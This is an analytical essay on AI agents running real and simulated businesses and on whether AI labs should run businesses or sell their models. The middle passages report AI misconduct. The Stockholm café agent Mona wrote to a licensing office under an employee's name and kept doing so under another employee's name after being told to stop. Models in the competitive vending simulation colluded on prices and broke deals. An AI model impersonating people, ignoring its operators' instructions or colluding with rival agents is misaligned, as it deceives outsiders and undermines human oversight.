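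The clearest failure of continuity came when Luna lost track of an attendance policy it had written months earlier. When an employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, Luna issued warnings and arranged extra training but took no further action. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at Andon Labs reviewed the decision and carried it out.

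Accounts conflict over how much Luna decides. *On Running a Real Business*, a post under Luna's name, describes it ordering tinned seafood, agreeing terms with artists and changing work schedules without human approval. A clerk at the shop told IEEE Spectrum, "It's almost like I'm running the store", and compared Luna to an AI with a checklist. Both accounts could be accurate, because Luna can place an order alone but sees the shop only through cameras and photographs. It repeatedly asked the clerk to remove an electrical cover that it had mistaken for a loose coaster.

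By September the $100,000 was down to $60,000, and sales were far below what the shop spent on tokens, according to an SFGate report quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The shop had been open for about five months, and at that average pace the remaining money would last until spring 2027, though some of the early spending was for setup.

### A café in Stockholm

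Andon Labs' café opened on 18 April 2026 with a budget of about $21,000. Mona, an agent that runs on Google's Gemini, manages it, and human baristas make the coffee. Mona arranged the electricity and internet, opened accounts with wholesalers and advertised for staff. One barista got his job after a 30-minute interview with Mona, according to Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*. He was happy with his pay, but said Mona messaged him at night, forgot his holiday requests and regularly asked him to pay for supplies himself. Andon Labs employs the baristas, and said it would have stepped in if Mona had set low wages. Swedish labour inspectors looked into the café and passed it.

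Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones, 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves. The baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them. On some days Mona bought too much bread, and on others it ordered too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the context window, saying that Mona forgets an old order once it drops out of the window (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). That would explain the duplicate orders, but not why Mona bought eggs for a café that had no stove to cook them on.

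Some of the mistakes took up outsiders' time. Mona applied to the police for permission to put tables outside and attached its own sketch of a street it had never seen. The police sent the application back. Mona also emailed suppliers with the subject line "EMERGENCY" when it needed to undo an order. Willison (2026) argued in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that this was unethical because the outsiders had never agreed to take part, and that a person should approve any action that affects outsiders. Mona also wrote to the alcohol licensing office under an Andon Labs employee's name, expecting a faster reply. After Andon Labs told it to stop, it used another employee's name, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*.

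The café's sales soon fell. AP's *The barista is human* (2026) reported that it took more than $5,700 in its first few weeks, or very roughly $300 a day. One-time setup costs used up most of the budget. In November, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) found that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days. At that rate, each customer would have to spend about $30 to match the early takings. On many days, Mona's token costs equalled or exceeded the revenue.

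A busy café could easily cover a token bill that size. The bigger problem is that few people buy anything. The location or fading curiosity may be partly responsible, and plenty of new cafés lose money under human managers. Andon Labs has no comparable human-run café, so it's impossible to tell from the losses how much worse Mona is than an ordinary manager. The forgotten orders and policies are better evidence of poor management, since a competent manager who took notes would avoid most of those mistakes.

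### The simulated vending machine

Andon Labs also compares models under the same conditions in a simulation called Vending-Bench. In the second version, an agent manages a vending machine for a simulated year, handling stock, prices, daily fees and negotiations with suppliers, some of whom are dishonest. The main score is the average over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

In a competitive version that Andon Labs reported in August 2026, three models ran rival machines on the same street. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The models also tried to coordinate their prices. Andon Labs has estimated that a good strategy would earn about $63,000 in a year in the version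 without rivals. Competition lowers each machine's potential earnings, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the models probably have a lot of room to improve. Newer models don't always do better. Claude Fable 5 underperformed when Andon Labs tested it, according to Distill Intelligence's *Andon Labs*.

The simulation is a fair test of whether an agent can stay coherent for a long time, but it leaves out baristas, permits, and equipment that no software can control. It also leaves out the most important decision, which business to run, because Andon Labs has already made it. Andon Labs also made that decision for the shop and the café. Luna could pick candles over cushions, but it could not decide that the neighbourhood didn't need another gift shop and refuse the lease.

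### Why success at research tasks may not carry over

Labs have made fast progress on tasks with a clear test of success. Code passes its tests or fails them, and a training run going wrong usually leaves signs in the data. Developers can use such tests to train models, and agents can use them to correct their work before anyone sees it.

An agent running a shop gets slower and less clear feedback. If candles sell badly in May, the cause could be the price, the scent, the weather or the decision to sell candles at all, and the agent can't rerun the month with different stock to find out. Customers also react to what the agent does, and some try to exploit it. Anthropic thought that many of Claudius's problems came from its training to be helpful, which suits an assistant but not a shopkeeper negotiating prices.

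The evaluator METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, and judged that help from AI probably explained most of the speed-up. The Rundown AI notes that such gains may not carry over to research with less clear goals. They seem even less likely to carry over to choosing stock for a gift shop.

A lab would therefore do better to start with a business where most of the work can be checked. Bookkeeping is a good candidate because the accounts have to match the bank statements. Antibody screening is another because a laboratory test can show whether a molecule binds. In both, a person could make the decisions that are hard to check, as Mithril's founder did.

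### How small errors add up

Suppose an agent gets each step of a job right 99% of the time, and the job fails if any step is wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance of completing n steps is 0.99^n. For 100 steps, that is about 37%.

Checking changes this a great deal. If a check after each step catches a share c of the errors, and the agent can fix every error it catches, each step succeeds with probability 1 − 0.01 × (1 − c).

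| Share of errors caught and fixed | Chance of completing 100 steps | Chance of completing 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | Less than 0.01% |
| 50% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

If a check catches 90% of an agent's errors, the agent can take on a job ten times as long with the same chance of success. But that chance falls again if the job keeps getting longer, as it does when an agent runs a business with no set end.

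These figures assume that the check works equally well on every error. A second agent running on the same model may miss the same mistakes that the first one makes, as Seymour Cash did with the onion contract. It also matters how soon a mistake is found. In October 2026 OpenAI withdrew three mathematical manuscripts the day after releasing them, because a sign error had undermined one argument and other work that depended on it. The café's staff often found out about a mistake only when the delivery arrived.

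In another way the chain is too pessimistic, because most businesses survive a wrong step. The café, for example, stayed open after its mistake with the eggs. For work like this, adding up the cost of the errors makes more sense than asking whether there were any. Suppose an insurer pays 1,000 claims at about $15,000 each, the Travelers average, and loses $150,000 because 1% of them are entirely fraudulent. A check that stops nine out of ten of those payments saves $135,000, so it is worth up to $135 a claim. That would pay for an hour or more of a human adjuster's time on every file, and a lab-run insurer might reasonably spend it that way until its agents could catch each other's mistakes.

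## Whether a model is worth more used than sold

A lab whose agents could run a business would still have to decide whether it would earn more by running one or by selling the model to companies already in that business. In May 2026, Marcus Abramovitch argued in *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)* that labs would probably eventually make money by using their models themselves. Alex Kantrowitz made a related argument that July in Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*.

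### The argument

Abramovitch starts with the labs' finances. OpenAI and Anthropic were each valued at about $900 billion but were spending more cash than they took in, and he thought investors would fund roughly one more round of losses. Labs can't easily cut costs, because a lab that stops training larger models falls behind. They therefore need more income, and he doubts that selling access to their models can supply enough. His argument has four premises.

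A lab's lead over its rivals may last only months. Abramovitch estimates that developers of open models, which anyone can download and run, take 6 to 12 months to catch up. They can use distillation, which means training a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers. Kantrowitz reaches a similar view because he expects five, six or seven labs at the top, including Chinese developers of open models and companies such as Google and Meta that can afford to ignore profit for a while.

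On this argument, price competition keeps a seller from capturing most of what its model is worth. Customers can easily switch suppliers, and Abramovitch expects most firms to prefer paying much less for slightly less intelligence. Some would pay 10 or 100 times the current price, but a lab can't easily tell which. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told CNBC in July 2026 that this was the first year that AI spending had become a big topic, and that everyone was asking how to reduce it or get more value from it. That fits the argument, though customers would also say this if their bills had simply grown. But a commenter on Abramovitch's essay cited an estimate that Anthropic's gross margin was over 70%, which would mean that it charged more than three times what it cost to serve its models. That margin also has to cover training, but on that estimate competition had not pushed prices down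 to the cost of serving.

Abramovitch also proposes that an advantage's total value is inversely proportional to the number of firms that have it, and that those firms divide this value among themselves. An advantage worth $100 million to one firm would be worth $50 million in total to two firms, or $25 million each, and $25 million in total to four, or about $6 million each. He gives no data for this rule, and it probably overstates how quickly the value falls in most industries.

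Finally, a lab that uses its own model keeps the whole gain, while a lab that sells it has to leave some of the gain to the customer. If all four premises hold, the lab should keep its best model to itself and use it to run its own businesses.

Kantrowitz draws a different conclusion from much the same facts. In his view, a lab with a long lead should sell its model at a high markup, and labs that are roughly tied should sell the best products built on their models. A lab with a narrow lead, which is how he saw OpenAI and Anthropic, might do best to withhold its newest model and build products that competitors can't match. It would mostly sell its own software, such as Claude Code, rather than run an insurer or a trading firm. He says readers should stop ruling out withholding, whereas Abramovitch thinks it is the most likely outcome.

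### Why knowledge is hard to sell

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, explained why an owner of valuable knowledge might do better to use it than to sell it. A buyer can't tell what a piece of information is worth until he has seen it, and by then he has it for nothing. Without legal protection, a single buyer can also copy the information cheaply and destroy the seller's monopoly, so the owner can keep a monopoly only by using the information himself. Arrow added that this may not help much if the owner is worse than others at exploiting it.

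Selling model access avoids much of this problem. An insurer can try a model on a hundred old claims for a small sum, and it receives only the answers, not the model. Leppälä (2013), in *Arrow's Paradox and Markets for Nonproprietary Information*, argues more generally that buyers can often judge in advance whether information is relevant to them, so their doubts are about whether the seller can obtain it and will disclose it reliably. A lab that has served customers for years can settle most of these doubts.

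Competitors can still copy a model through distillation, which means training their own model on its answers. Every answer sold to a customer could be used this way, so selling a model may shorten the lead that made it valuable. Altman is less worried about this than Abramovitch. According to 龙, in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, Altman said distillation was not among his ten biggest concerns, because even a modest profit on trillions of dollars of sales would pay for training. He is betting that OpenAI can sell so much that it doesn't need a monopoly, but its current sales are far below trillions.

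Arrow's problem is more serious for a model's findings than for the model itself. If a lab's agents notice that a company's shares are underpriced, the lab can't describe the opportunity to a buyer without giving it away.

### Why firms license to competitors anyway

Large chemical companies often license their technology to competitors, though Arrow's reasoning suggests that companies would rarely do so. *Licensing the Market for Technology* (Arora and Fosfuri, 1999) explains this with two effects. The licensor gains part of the new competitor's profit (the revenue effect), but loses some profit on its own sales because it faces more competition (rent dissipation).

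Let π(N) be each firm's profit when N firms make the product. If the licensor collects all of the newcomer's profit, granting one licence changes its income by

2π(N + 1) − π(N)

In a standard model of competition with a straight-line demand curve and equal costs, each of N firms earns a profit π(N) proportional to 1/(N + 1)². If a licensor could collect all of the newcomer's profit, a monopolist would lose about 11% of its income by granting a licence. A firm that already has one competitor would gain 12.5%, because the competitor bears part of the loss. In practice a licensor collects only a share of the newcomer's profit. The firm with one competitor would need at least 78% of that profit to come out ahead, and a firm with three competitors would need only 44%.

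Arora and Fosfuri find that research laboratories license more than producers do, because laboratories have no sales of their own to lose. Likewise, a frontier lab that doesn't sell insurance has no insurance sales to lose by supplying insurers. The theory explains fairly well why labs began as sellers. It also predicts that a lab that enters an industry will become less willing to supply the other firms there.

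Some evidence suggests that the loss of sales is real. *I never promised you a rose garden* found that firms that licensed out valuable technology gained market share more slowly and asked for stronger payment terms. But a firm that already expects to lose market share has more reason to license, so the licences may not have caused the slower growth.

A firm is more likely to sell its technology when other firms own similar technology. Two such firms may each find it profitable to license even though both would be richer if neither did. Arora and Fosfuri show that sometimes each firm does best to do what the others do, so an industry can settle into either licensing or holding back. AI labs are now selling, so a lab that alone withheld its model would mostly send its customers to competitors, unless it was well ahead. This is a problem for Abramovitch's argument, which starts from labs that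 are not far ahead.

### A worked example

Suppose four firms sell the same product at a price P = 100 − Q, where Q is their total output. Making each unit costs a firm 60, and a lab has a model that would cut this to 40. In the kind of competition named after the economist Antoine Augustin Cournot, each firm chooses how much to produce, taking the others' output as given. With this demand curve, a firm with unit cost c does best to produce P − c units, so it earns (P − c)². Adding up the output of n firms gives

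P = (100 + sum of the firms' unit costs) / (n + 1)

Before the model arrives, the price is 340/5 = 68 and each firm earns 64.

If the lab keeps the model and enters as a fifth firm, the price falls to 380/6, or about 63. The lab earns about 544 before the cost of entering, and the other four earn about 11 each.

If the lab instead sells the model to all four for a flat fee, the price falls to 52 and each firm earns 144 before paying the fee. A firm that refused while the others bought would face a price of 55, below its cost of 60, and would have to stop producing. Each firm would therefore pay up to 144, and the lab could collect 576.

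Selling is worth slightly more than entry if the lab can collect the full 576. Entry is worth more if the lab would collect less than about 95% of that amount. If entry costs 150, that threshold falls to about 68%.

Whether a lab could capture that much depends on how its customers bargain. If the four firms negotiated together, they could threaten to go on as before, earning 64 each, and would pay at most 80 each, or 320 in total. But if the lab could credibly threaten to enter the market and leave them with 11 each unless they paid, it could ask for almost 532 in total without ever entering.

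The lab could also sell to only two of the firms. The price would then be 60, the two buyers would earn 400 each, and the firms without the model would make nothing. By making the firms compete for the two licences, the lab could collect up to 800. That is well above what it would earn by entering the market itself, and someone else would run the business. A lab with a strong model might therefore prefer an exclusive partnership to either an open API or a business of its own.

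Labs charge by use in practice, which changes the comparison again. Sandrini (2023) notes that a fee on each unit can't exceed the cost that the technology saves. With identical customers, the seller then earns most by licensing all of them. In the example, the highest possible fee is 20. The firms' costs, including the fee, stay at 60, the price stays at 68, and the lab collects 20 on each of 32 units, or 640. This earns the lab more than the flat fee because it keeps competition among the four firms from passing the savings on to buyers. The lab now earns more by entering the market only if it can charge a fee of less than about 15 a unit, or less than about 10 if entering costs 150.

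The lab can also use the model and sell it at the same time. If it enters the market and supplies its four competitors at 20 a unit, it earns the same 544 from its own sales plus about 267 in fees, or 811 in all.

The table also covers two cases in which another lab sells a competing model at cost. In one, the competing model is slightly weaker and cuts the unit cost to 45. In the other, it is just as good.

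| What the lab does | No competing model | Slightly weaker model sold at cost | Equal model sold at cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells to all four for the highest flat fee | 576 | 320 | 0 |
| Sells to all four at the highest fee per unit | 640 | 220 | 0 |
| Keeps the model and enters | 544 | 178 | 100 |
| Enters and also sells at the highest fee per unit | 811 | 344 | 100 |

All the figures exclude entry costs. Once an equal model is on sale, selling earns nothing and entry earns 100, so a lab that spent 150 to enter would lose 50 that year. Abramovitch's catch-up premise therefore weakens the case for both plans, since the lab would earn nothing from selling its model and only the ordinary profit of a fifth competitor from its own business.

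In the most realistic case, competitors have access to a slightly weaker model, and the lab gains nothing by withholding its own. The weaker model already lets them cut their unit cost to 45. If the lab sells them the better model for 5 a unit, their cost including the fee is still 45, and the lab earns the fee. Withholding makes sense only if the lab can't charge for most of its lead. If there is no competing model, a lab that has entered the market should keep supplying its competitors if it can charge at least 10 a unit, half of what the model saves them, and stop if it can't.

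The example therefore supports labs that run businesses more than labs that keep their models to themselves. It also favors the lab by assuming that it can run the business as cheaply as firms with years of experience. If the lab's unit cost were 50 instead of 40, entering with no competing model on sale would earn 225, and a flat-fee seller would need to capture only 39% of the 576 to do better.

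### Objections

Kantrowitz himself thinks withholding the model would probably demolish API revenue. The worked example understates this cost because it has only one industry. Suppose there are ten like it and the lab can enter only one. The lab earns 544 if it withholds the model from everyone, but it could collect up to 5,760 by selling in all ten, so selling is better even if it captures only 10% of that. Withholding a general model to protect a business in one industry is expensive because the model is useful to almost every industry.

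A lab could reduce the loss by withholding only its newest model for a few months while it kept selling the previous one. It would then lose only the extra amount customers would have paid for the newer model. Abramovitch thinks labs are already starting to do this, keeping new models in-house for longer than safety testing requires. A lab could also delay a release for other reasons, such as a shortage of computing power to serve the model.

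That shortage is an objection to a lab running its own businesses, because computing power used by its insurer can't serve its customers. The insurer has to earn more from that power than the customers would pay for it. The commenter who discussed Anthropic's margin roughly estimated that, if the company's revenue was running at $44 billion a year, it earned about $22 billion in gross profit from about one gigawatt of computing capacity. On those figures, a business that used 1% of the capacity would have to earn over $220 million a year, after paying for the computing, to be worth running.

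OpenAI's history partly supports this objection. In early 2025, according to 龙, OpenAI worried that it had bought more computing power than it could sell, so it expanded into consumer apps and media, partly to use the chips. Demand then grew much faster than expected, and OpenAI cut back to its main business of selling AI.

But many businesses wouldn't need much computing. Handling an insurance claim takes a few calls and documents, and the insurer's income depends far more on premiums and losses than on tokens. The shortage matters more for research that tests millions of possibilities. Scarce computing also weakens the argument that sellers can't make money, because a lab that can't serve everyone has little reason to cut its prices.

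Another commenter asked how a lab would get around the fact that the whole world will be able to do in 12 months whatever the lab can do now. The answer depends largely on how long the business takes to set up. If a lab needs two years to open an insurer, a one-year lead ends before it sells a policy, and it is left with the 100 in the table's last column. Even that figure would fall if more firms entered. A short lead is worth most where a lab can start immediately or turn the lead into a longer-lasting advantage, such as a patent or many loyal customers.

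The same commenter asked why shopping centres rent space to shops instead of running the shops themselves. The obvious answer is that a clothing chain knows more about clothes than the landlord does. Labs are in the landlord's position wherever the work requires licences and expertise that a model doesn't supply. The comparison is weaker where the model does most of the work, because an agent might choose the stock and serve the customers, which a landlord's building doesn't do.

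Altman has publicly rejected hoarding OpenAI's best AI. "I want to put that in everyone's hands," he said in an interview that Big Technology quoted, adding that concentrated power over AI was "a terrifying thing". He gave a similar warning in August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). In the interview that 龙 reported, he also said that OpenAI did not want to swallow every startup and company, but to be a platform others could build on.

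These statements are some evidence of what OpenAI will do, since its customers and staff would notice if it went back on them. But a company that sells AI would be expected to say such things, and Altman could change his mind. OpenAI could also keep its promise to put models in everyone's hands while entering an industry and continuing to supply its competitors there. In the worked example, this is the most profitable choice when no equal model is on sale. Competing with a few companies would also be consistent with not wanting to swallow every company.

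### Trading

Trading on financial markets fits Abramovitch's premises better than most industries do. Suppose a firm uses a model to work out from an earnings report that a share priced at $50 is worth $52. The first firm to do so can buy at close to $50 until its own purchases push up the price. If ten firms have the same model, they all buy at about the same time and the price reaches $52 almost immediately, leaving little profit for any of them. In Cournot competition with equal costs, by contrast, four firms together still earn 64% of a monopolist's profit.

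A lab can't do much in trading with a model it has already released, because trading firms can buy access to the same one. It would need an unreleased model, so trading gives a lab a much better reason to withhold a model than insurance does. Trading also suits a lab with a short lead over its competitors, because the lab could begin within weeks and wouldn't need to win customers. An exclusive deal with one trading firm would be a reasonable alternative, and Abramovitch says labs already work with trading firms.

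Trading revenue is large, though perhaps not large enough to replace selling models. Abramovitch puts the industry's net trading revenue at about $200 billion a year, with as much as $50 billion going to a single firm. A lab that won 5% of the total would have $10 billion a year before salaries and other costs. It would need 11% to match the $22 billion gross profit that the commenter estimates for Anthropic. Trading could still be worthwhile in addition to selling models, and especially for a lab that sells nothing yet, as in the rumour about Safe Superintelligence.

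Situational Awareness, a fund that uses AI to help choose its investments, lost 65% after fees in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* (2026). Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, runs the fund. It nearly collapsed in July, when AI shares fell and banks demanded more security for their loans, and it had to sell much of its portfolio to the investment firm Citadel.

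The fund's loss does not show that AI is bad at trading, because it had other causes. *AI-Driven Hedge Fund Spends $49,315 a Day On Claude* (Duprey, 2026) reports that the fund had borrowed heavily, with leverage as high as four times its own capital, and that three AI infrastructure suppliers made up three-quarters of its portfolio. At four times leverage, a 25% fall in the portfolio wipes out all of a fund's capital, whether a person or a model picked the shares.

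The fund was also making a different kind of bet from the one Abramovitch describes. It held large positions because it expected the AI industry to keep growing, as many other investors did. A lab trading on a better model would more likely look for many small mispricings that others had missed. Situational Awareness also had no private model. It was paying Anthropic about $18 million a year for Claude, which any competing fund could also buy.

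Hedgeweek reports that the fund was still up 88.5% for the year through September, which implies that it had grown its money more than fivefold by the end of June. Heavy borrowing and a concentrated bet on rising shares can explain that gain as well as the later fall, so the good months don't show that AI is a brilliant investor. The lesson for a lab is only about debt. If it invests borrowed money, banks could force it to sell before prices move as its model predicted, even if the predictions are right.

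In October, many hedge funds lost money on technology shares they held in common, according to Hedgeweek's *Crowded trades trigger widespread hedge fund losses as October selloff extends* (2026). Funds that rely on the same model might crowd into the same positions more often. If so, selling a model widely would expose its users to a shared risk as well as reduce their advantage. A lab that kept its model private could partly avoid both problems.

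### Drug discovery

A trading edge disappears once other firms act on it, but a drug company can patent a molecule. Patents usually last 20 years from filing, so a lab with only a six-month lead could use it to find molecules that nobody else could legally sell for many years. But if a drug is approved 12 years after filing, in line with the estimate from Novartis's chief executive, only about eight years of protection remain. If AI shortens the wait as much as he hoped, 12 or 13 years remain.

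Patents preserve only part of the advantage. A patent on one antibody may not stop a competitor from finding another that does the same job. In its allergy work for Divergence Labs, for example, Claude found 20 antibodies for the same task. As more drugmakers get access to strong models, they will probably race to patent the most promising targets, and an unreleased model would help a lab win some of those races. The lab would keep those patents even if a competitor got the same model a year later.

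A patent also solves much of Arrow's problem. The lab can show a drugmaker exactly what molecule it has found, let the drugmaker test it, and still own it. The lab can license the molecule and leave the human trials, manufacturing and sales to a company that knows how to do them. Drug discovery therefore gives a lab a good reason to use its own model, but a weaker reason to become a full drug company.

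Selling Claude does little harm to Anthropic's drug business while that business keeps to rare diseases, because the drugmakers that use Claude mostly work on other diseases. The company would have more reason to withhold a model if the business moved into common diseases, where Anthropic's customers would be trying to patent treatments for the same patients.

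## What a lab needs besides the model

The Cournot example assumed that a lab could run a business as cheaply as firms with years of experience. Besides its model, an AI lab that wants to sell medicines needs laboratories, data from past trials, permission to sell and doctors who trust the product. It can build these things, buy them, or leave them to a drugmaker and sell it access to the model. Economists who study the theory of the firm try to explain which of these a company should choose.

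### The cost of using a market

Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, argued that firms exist, even though prices can coordinate production without them, because using a market costs something. A buyer has to find out the prices, then negotiate and sign a contract for each exchange. An employee signs one contract and then follows instructions within agreed limits. But managing people also costs something, and Coase expected this cost to rise as a firm took on more transactions, especially different kinds. A firm should therefore grow until organising one more transaction itself would cost as much as carrying it out on the market, or as much as it would cost another firm to organise it.

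Suppose the transaction is finding an antibody for a muscle disease. If a lab sells model access to a drugmaker, the two have to agree on the price, who may see the drugmaker's data, and what happens when the lab replaces the model. A lab that does the research itself avoids this negotiation, but its managers, who know how to train models, then have to manage biologists. By Coase's rule, the lab should do the research itself only if managing that work costs less than dealing with the drugmaker. The lab can also decide separately for each step, such as finding the antibody itself and leaving the manufacturing to another company.

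Coase also argued that people with better knowledge can profit from it without running a business, by selling advice or contracting with producers. Owning the best model is therefore not enough reason for a lab to enter an industry, unless the lab has trouble selling the model's knowledge.

### Hold-up

Williamson's Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), explains which transactions are risky to leave to a market. The most important factor is asset specificity, which is how much value an investment loses if its owner has to put it to another use or find another partner. When investments are generic, either side can walk away and a simple contract works well. After a specific investment, a buyer who could once choose among many suppliers may depend on one. No contract covers everything that might happen, so the supplier can demand better terms when something unexpected comes up,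 a problem economists call hold-up.

Suppose a drugmaker could spend $60 million fitting its data, robots and procedures to one lab's model. The result would be worth $90 million with that model and $10 million with any other. Once it has spent the money, the drugmaker would lose $80 million by switching. If a gap in the contract lets the lab renegotiate, and the two split that $80 million evenly, the drugmaker ends up with $50 million, less than it spent. A drugmaker that expects this won't invest, even though the project would have created $30 million of value.

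If one company owned both sides, it would have no reason to exploit one side's dependence on the other. A long contract with strong guarantees could also help, or the drugmaker could design its systems to work with several models. Williamson notes that making an investment less specific to one partner usually reduces its performance somewhat.

This theory explains fairly well why labs mostly sell access today. Many customers can switch models easily, so a simple contract carries little risk for them. The theory also fits Mithril Medicine's decision to pay outside laboratories for experiments, if other laboratories could have done the same work. Williamson counted more than 800 empirical tests of the theory by 2006, and they broadly supported it.

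The theory also has to explain why a lab shouldn't own everything. A lab could buy a drugmaker and promise to step in only when that would help. In principle, the combined company could never do worse than the two separate ones. Williamson thought the promise would fail because nobody can enforce it. The owner controls the accounts, so a lab could raise the internal price of computing power and eliminate its drug division's profit. Managers who expect this have less reason to earn the profit.

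### Who should own which assets

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, pointed out that this reasoning doesn't explain why a manager who behaves selfishly as an independent supplier would behave any better as an employee. They define ownership as residual control, the right to decide everything about an asset that the contract leaves open. Suppose a publisher orders a fixed number of books and then wants a second printing. If the contract doesn't mention one, whoever owns the printing press decides whether to print it.

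Residual control affects how much each side invests, because the owner can expect a better deal when the two renegotiate. If the drugmaker in the example owned a permanent copy of the model, it could keep the whole $90 million and would be willing to spend the $60 million. But the lab would then have little reason to keep improving that model for antibody research. Grossman and Hart conclude that one side should own both sets of assets when its investment matters much more than the other's, and that ownership should stay separate when both sides' investments matter.

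A lab's work on its model and tools may matter most in the early search for a molecule, which is a reason for the lab to own the project. Once human trials begin, the drugmaker's decisions about doses, patients and regulators matter at least as much, so a lab would do better to license a promising molecule to a drugmaker than to buy the drugmaker.

Grossman and Hart tested their theory on American insurance, where human sales agents sometimes own the list of their clients. An agent who owns the list can move the clients to another insurer. The theory predicts that agents will own the list where renewals depend on their effort. Agents who owned their lists brought in about 65% of premiums in property and casualty insurance, which includes car insurance, but about 12% in life insurance, where customers switch insurers less often. These figures are decades old, but a lab that wants to buy an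 insurer should still check who owns its client lists.

Ownership can also tie a business to the wrong model. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang et al., 2025) analyses a merger between a model developer and a company that adapts its model for users. The merged firm no longer charges itself a fee, so it invests more in adapting the model, but it gives up the option of using a competitor's model. The two companies' combined profit rises if experience with a model greatly reduces the cost of adapting it later, and can fall if this effect is weak. A lab-run insurer might be stuck with its parent's model after its competitors have switched to a better one.

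### Complementary assets

Complementary assets are the things a business needs besides its technology, such as licences, data, laboratories, sales channels and trust. Teece argues in *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation* that these assets often determine who profits from an invention. Some are generic, like the equipment for making running shoes, and an inventor can rent them from many suppliers. Others are specialised, meaning the invention depends on them, they depend on the invention, or both.

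If an invention is hard to copy, its owner has time to find partners or to build what it lacks. If it is easy to copy and the assets around it are generic, competitors can enter as easily as the inventor. If it is easy to copy but needs specialised assets, the inventor has to own those assets or at least secure access to them. Otherwise, most of the profit may go to the companies that have them.

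The British company EMI learned this with the CAT scanner, which it introduced in the United States in 1973. The scanner was complicated, so hospitals needed training and servicing, and EMI couldn't easily provide either. General Electric and Technicare already could, and they could also copy the scanner's main features. EMI had lost the lead by 1978. In 1979 its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the scanner, and the failing scanner business forced EMI to accept a takeover. Teece thinks EMI should have found a partner such as Siemens.

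A lab can sell a model's answers while keeping the model itself secret, much as the petrochemical firms Teece describes licensed a process but kept secret how to make its catalyst. A licensee that broke the agreement could lose its supply of catalyst and have to close its plant. But competitors can build a similar model, perhaps within a year. After that, an insurer with a licence, records of millions of past claims and loyal customers may profit more from AI than the lab that built the first one.

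This is the best argument for a lab to own an insurer, because the licence and customers would still be valuable after the lab lost its lead. But Teece also warns against building a specialised asset that imitators can build faster and more cheaply, and established insurers already have licences and customers. Drugs are a better case for the lab, because a patent gives it time to find a partner.

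### Do agents make firms larger or smaller?

Coase saw that an invention can change both the cost of managing work inside a firm and the cost of buying it on the market. If the telephone cut the cost of buying by more than it cut the cost of managing, firms would shrink. Suppose a lab can manage some work itself for $10 million or contract it out for $12 million. If agents halve both costs, the lab should still do the work itself. If they cut the cost of managing by 40% and the cost of contracting by 60%, managing costs $6 million and contracting $4.8 million, so the lab should contract it out.

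Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, explain why agents might make firms larger. Employees pass on information slowly and often need supervision to keep them from shirking. Agents can share information almost instantly, and developers can in principle design them not to shirk. A firm could then manage more work, and more kinds of work, especially if what its agents learn in one industry is useful in another. A lab moving into both insurance and drugs would need this ability to manage different kinds of work. Hadfield and Koh also warn that agents may be harder to control than employees, which would add to the cost of managing them.

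Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, separate an agent's competence at tasks from its ability to coordinate with others. In their main example, the number of workers at which a firm produces most per worker is

m = 1.75 / (1 − c) − 1

where c is the average coordination ability of its people and agents. At c = 0.75 the best size is 6. At 0.9 it is about 16, and at 0.95 it is 34. Once c reaches 1, output per worker keeps rising with size, and only the size of the market limits the firm. Competence doesn't appear in the formula at all. More competent agents produce more, but they don't make a large firm work better than a small one, and in the full model they can make firms smaller.

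The 1.75 is illustrative, and Imas and colleagues present their results as scenarios, not forecasts. A lab also can't yet count on agents to manage a conglomerate. Imas and colleagues think today's agents still coordinate poorly, and cite tests in which groups of agents failed at 41–87% of tasks. The shop agent Claudius and its AI chief executive had the same problem on a small scale.

Agents could also make it cheaper to deal with outsiders. *Going Headless?* (2026) and *The Headless Firm* (2026) both argue that this could move work out of firms. According to *Going Headless?*, customers in fields such as accounting and law bought complete AI products because combining separate parts was too much trouble. It argues that agents can now do much of that work, so customers will pay mainly for the parts that remain hard. *The Headless Firm* expects the savings to be uneven, because oversight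 requirements and records that are hard to move will keep some work together. If an insurer's agents can combine five suppliers' services into a claims department, a lab may do better selling the best of those services than owning the insurer.

A company may buy work cheaply and still be unable to defend it. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) notes that one organisation may own the model while another holds the evidence and review procedures needed to stand behind its output. For example, a drugmaker might have to explain to a regulator why an agent excluded certain patients from a trial, while the lab holds the relevant records. A contract guaranteeing the drugmaker access to those records could solve this. If the two can't agree on one, common ownership looks better.

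These arguments are mostly theoretical. Agents probably reduce both the cost of managing work inside a firm and the cost of buying it on the market, but nobody has shown which falls more, so the net effect on firm size is unsettled. Even if managing becomes much cheaper, a lab gains no advantage over drugmakers that can buy the same agents. Coase's rule compares the lab's costs with other firms' costs as well as with the market's, so the lab needs agents that others can't get, or to be better at using them.

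### Five industries compared

The table gives rough judgments about what a lab would need in five industries.

| Industry | Licences | Private data | Physical work | Client trust | Time to verify results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
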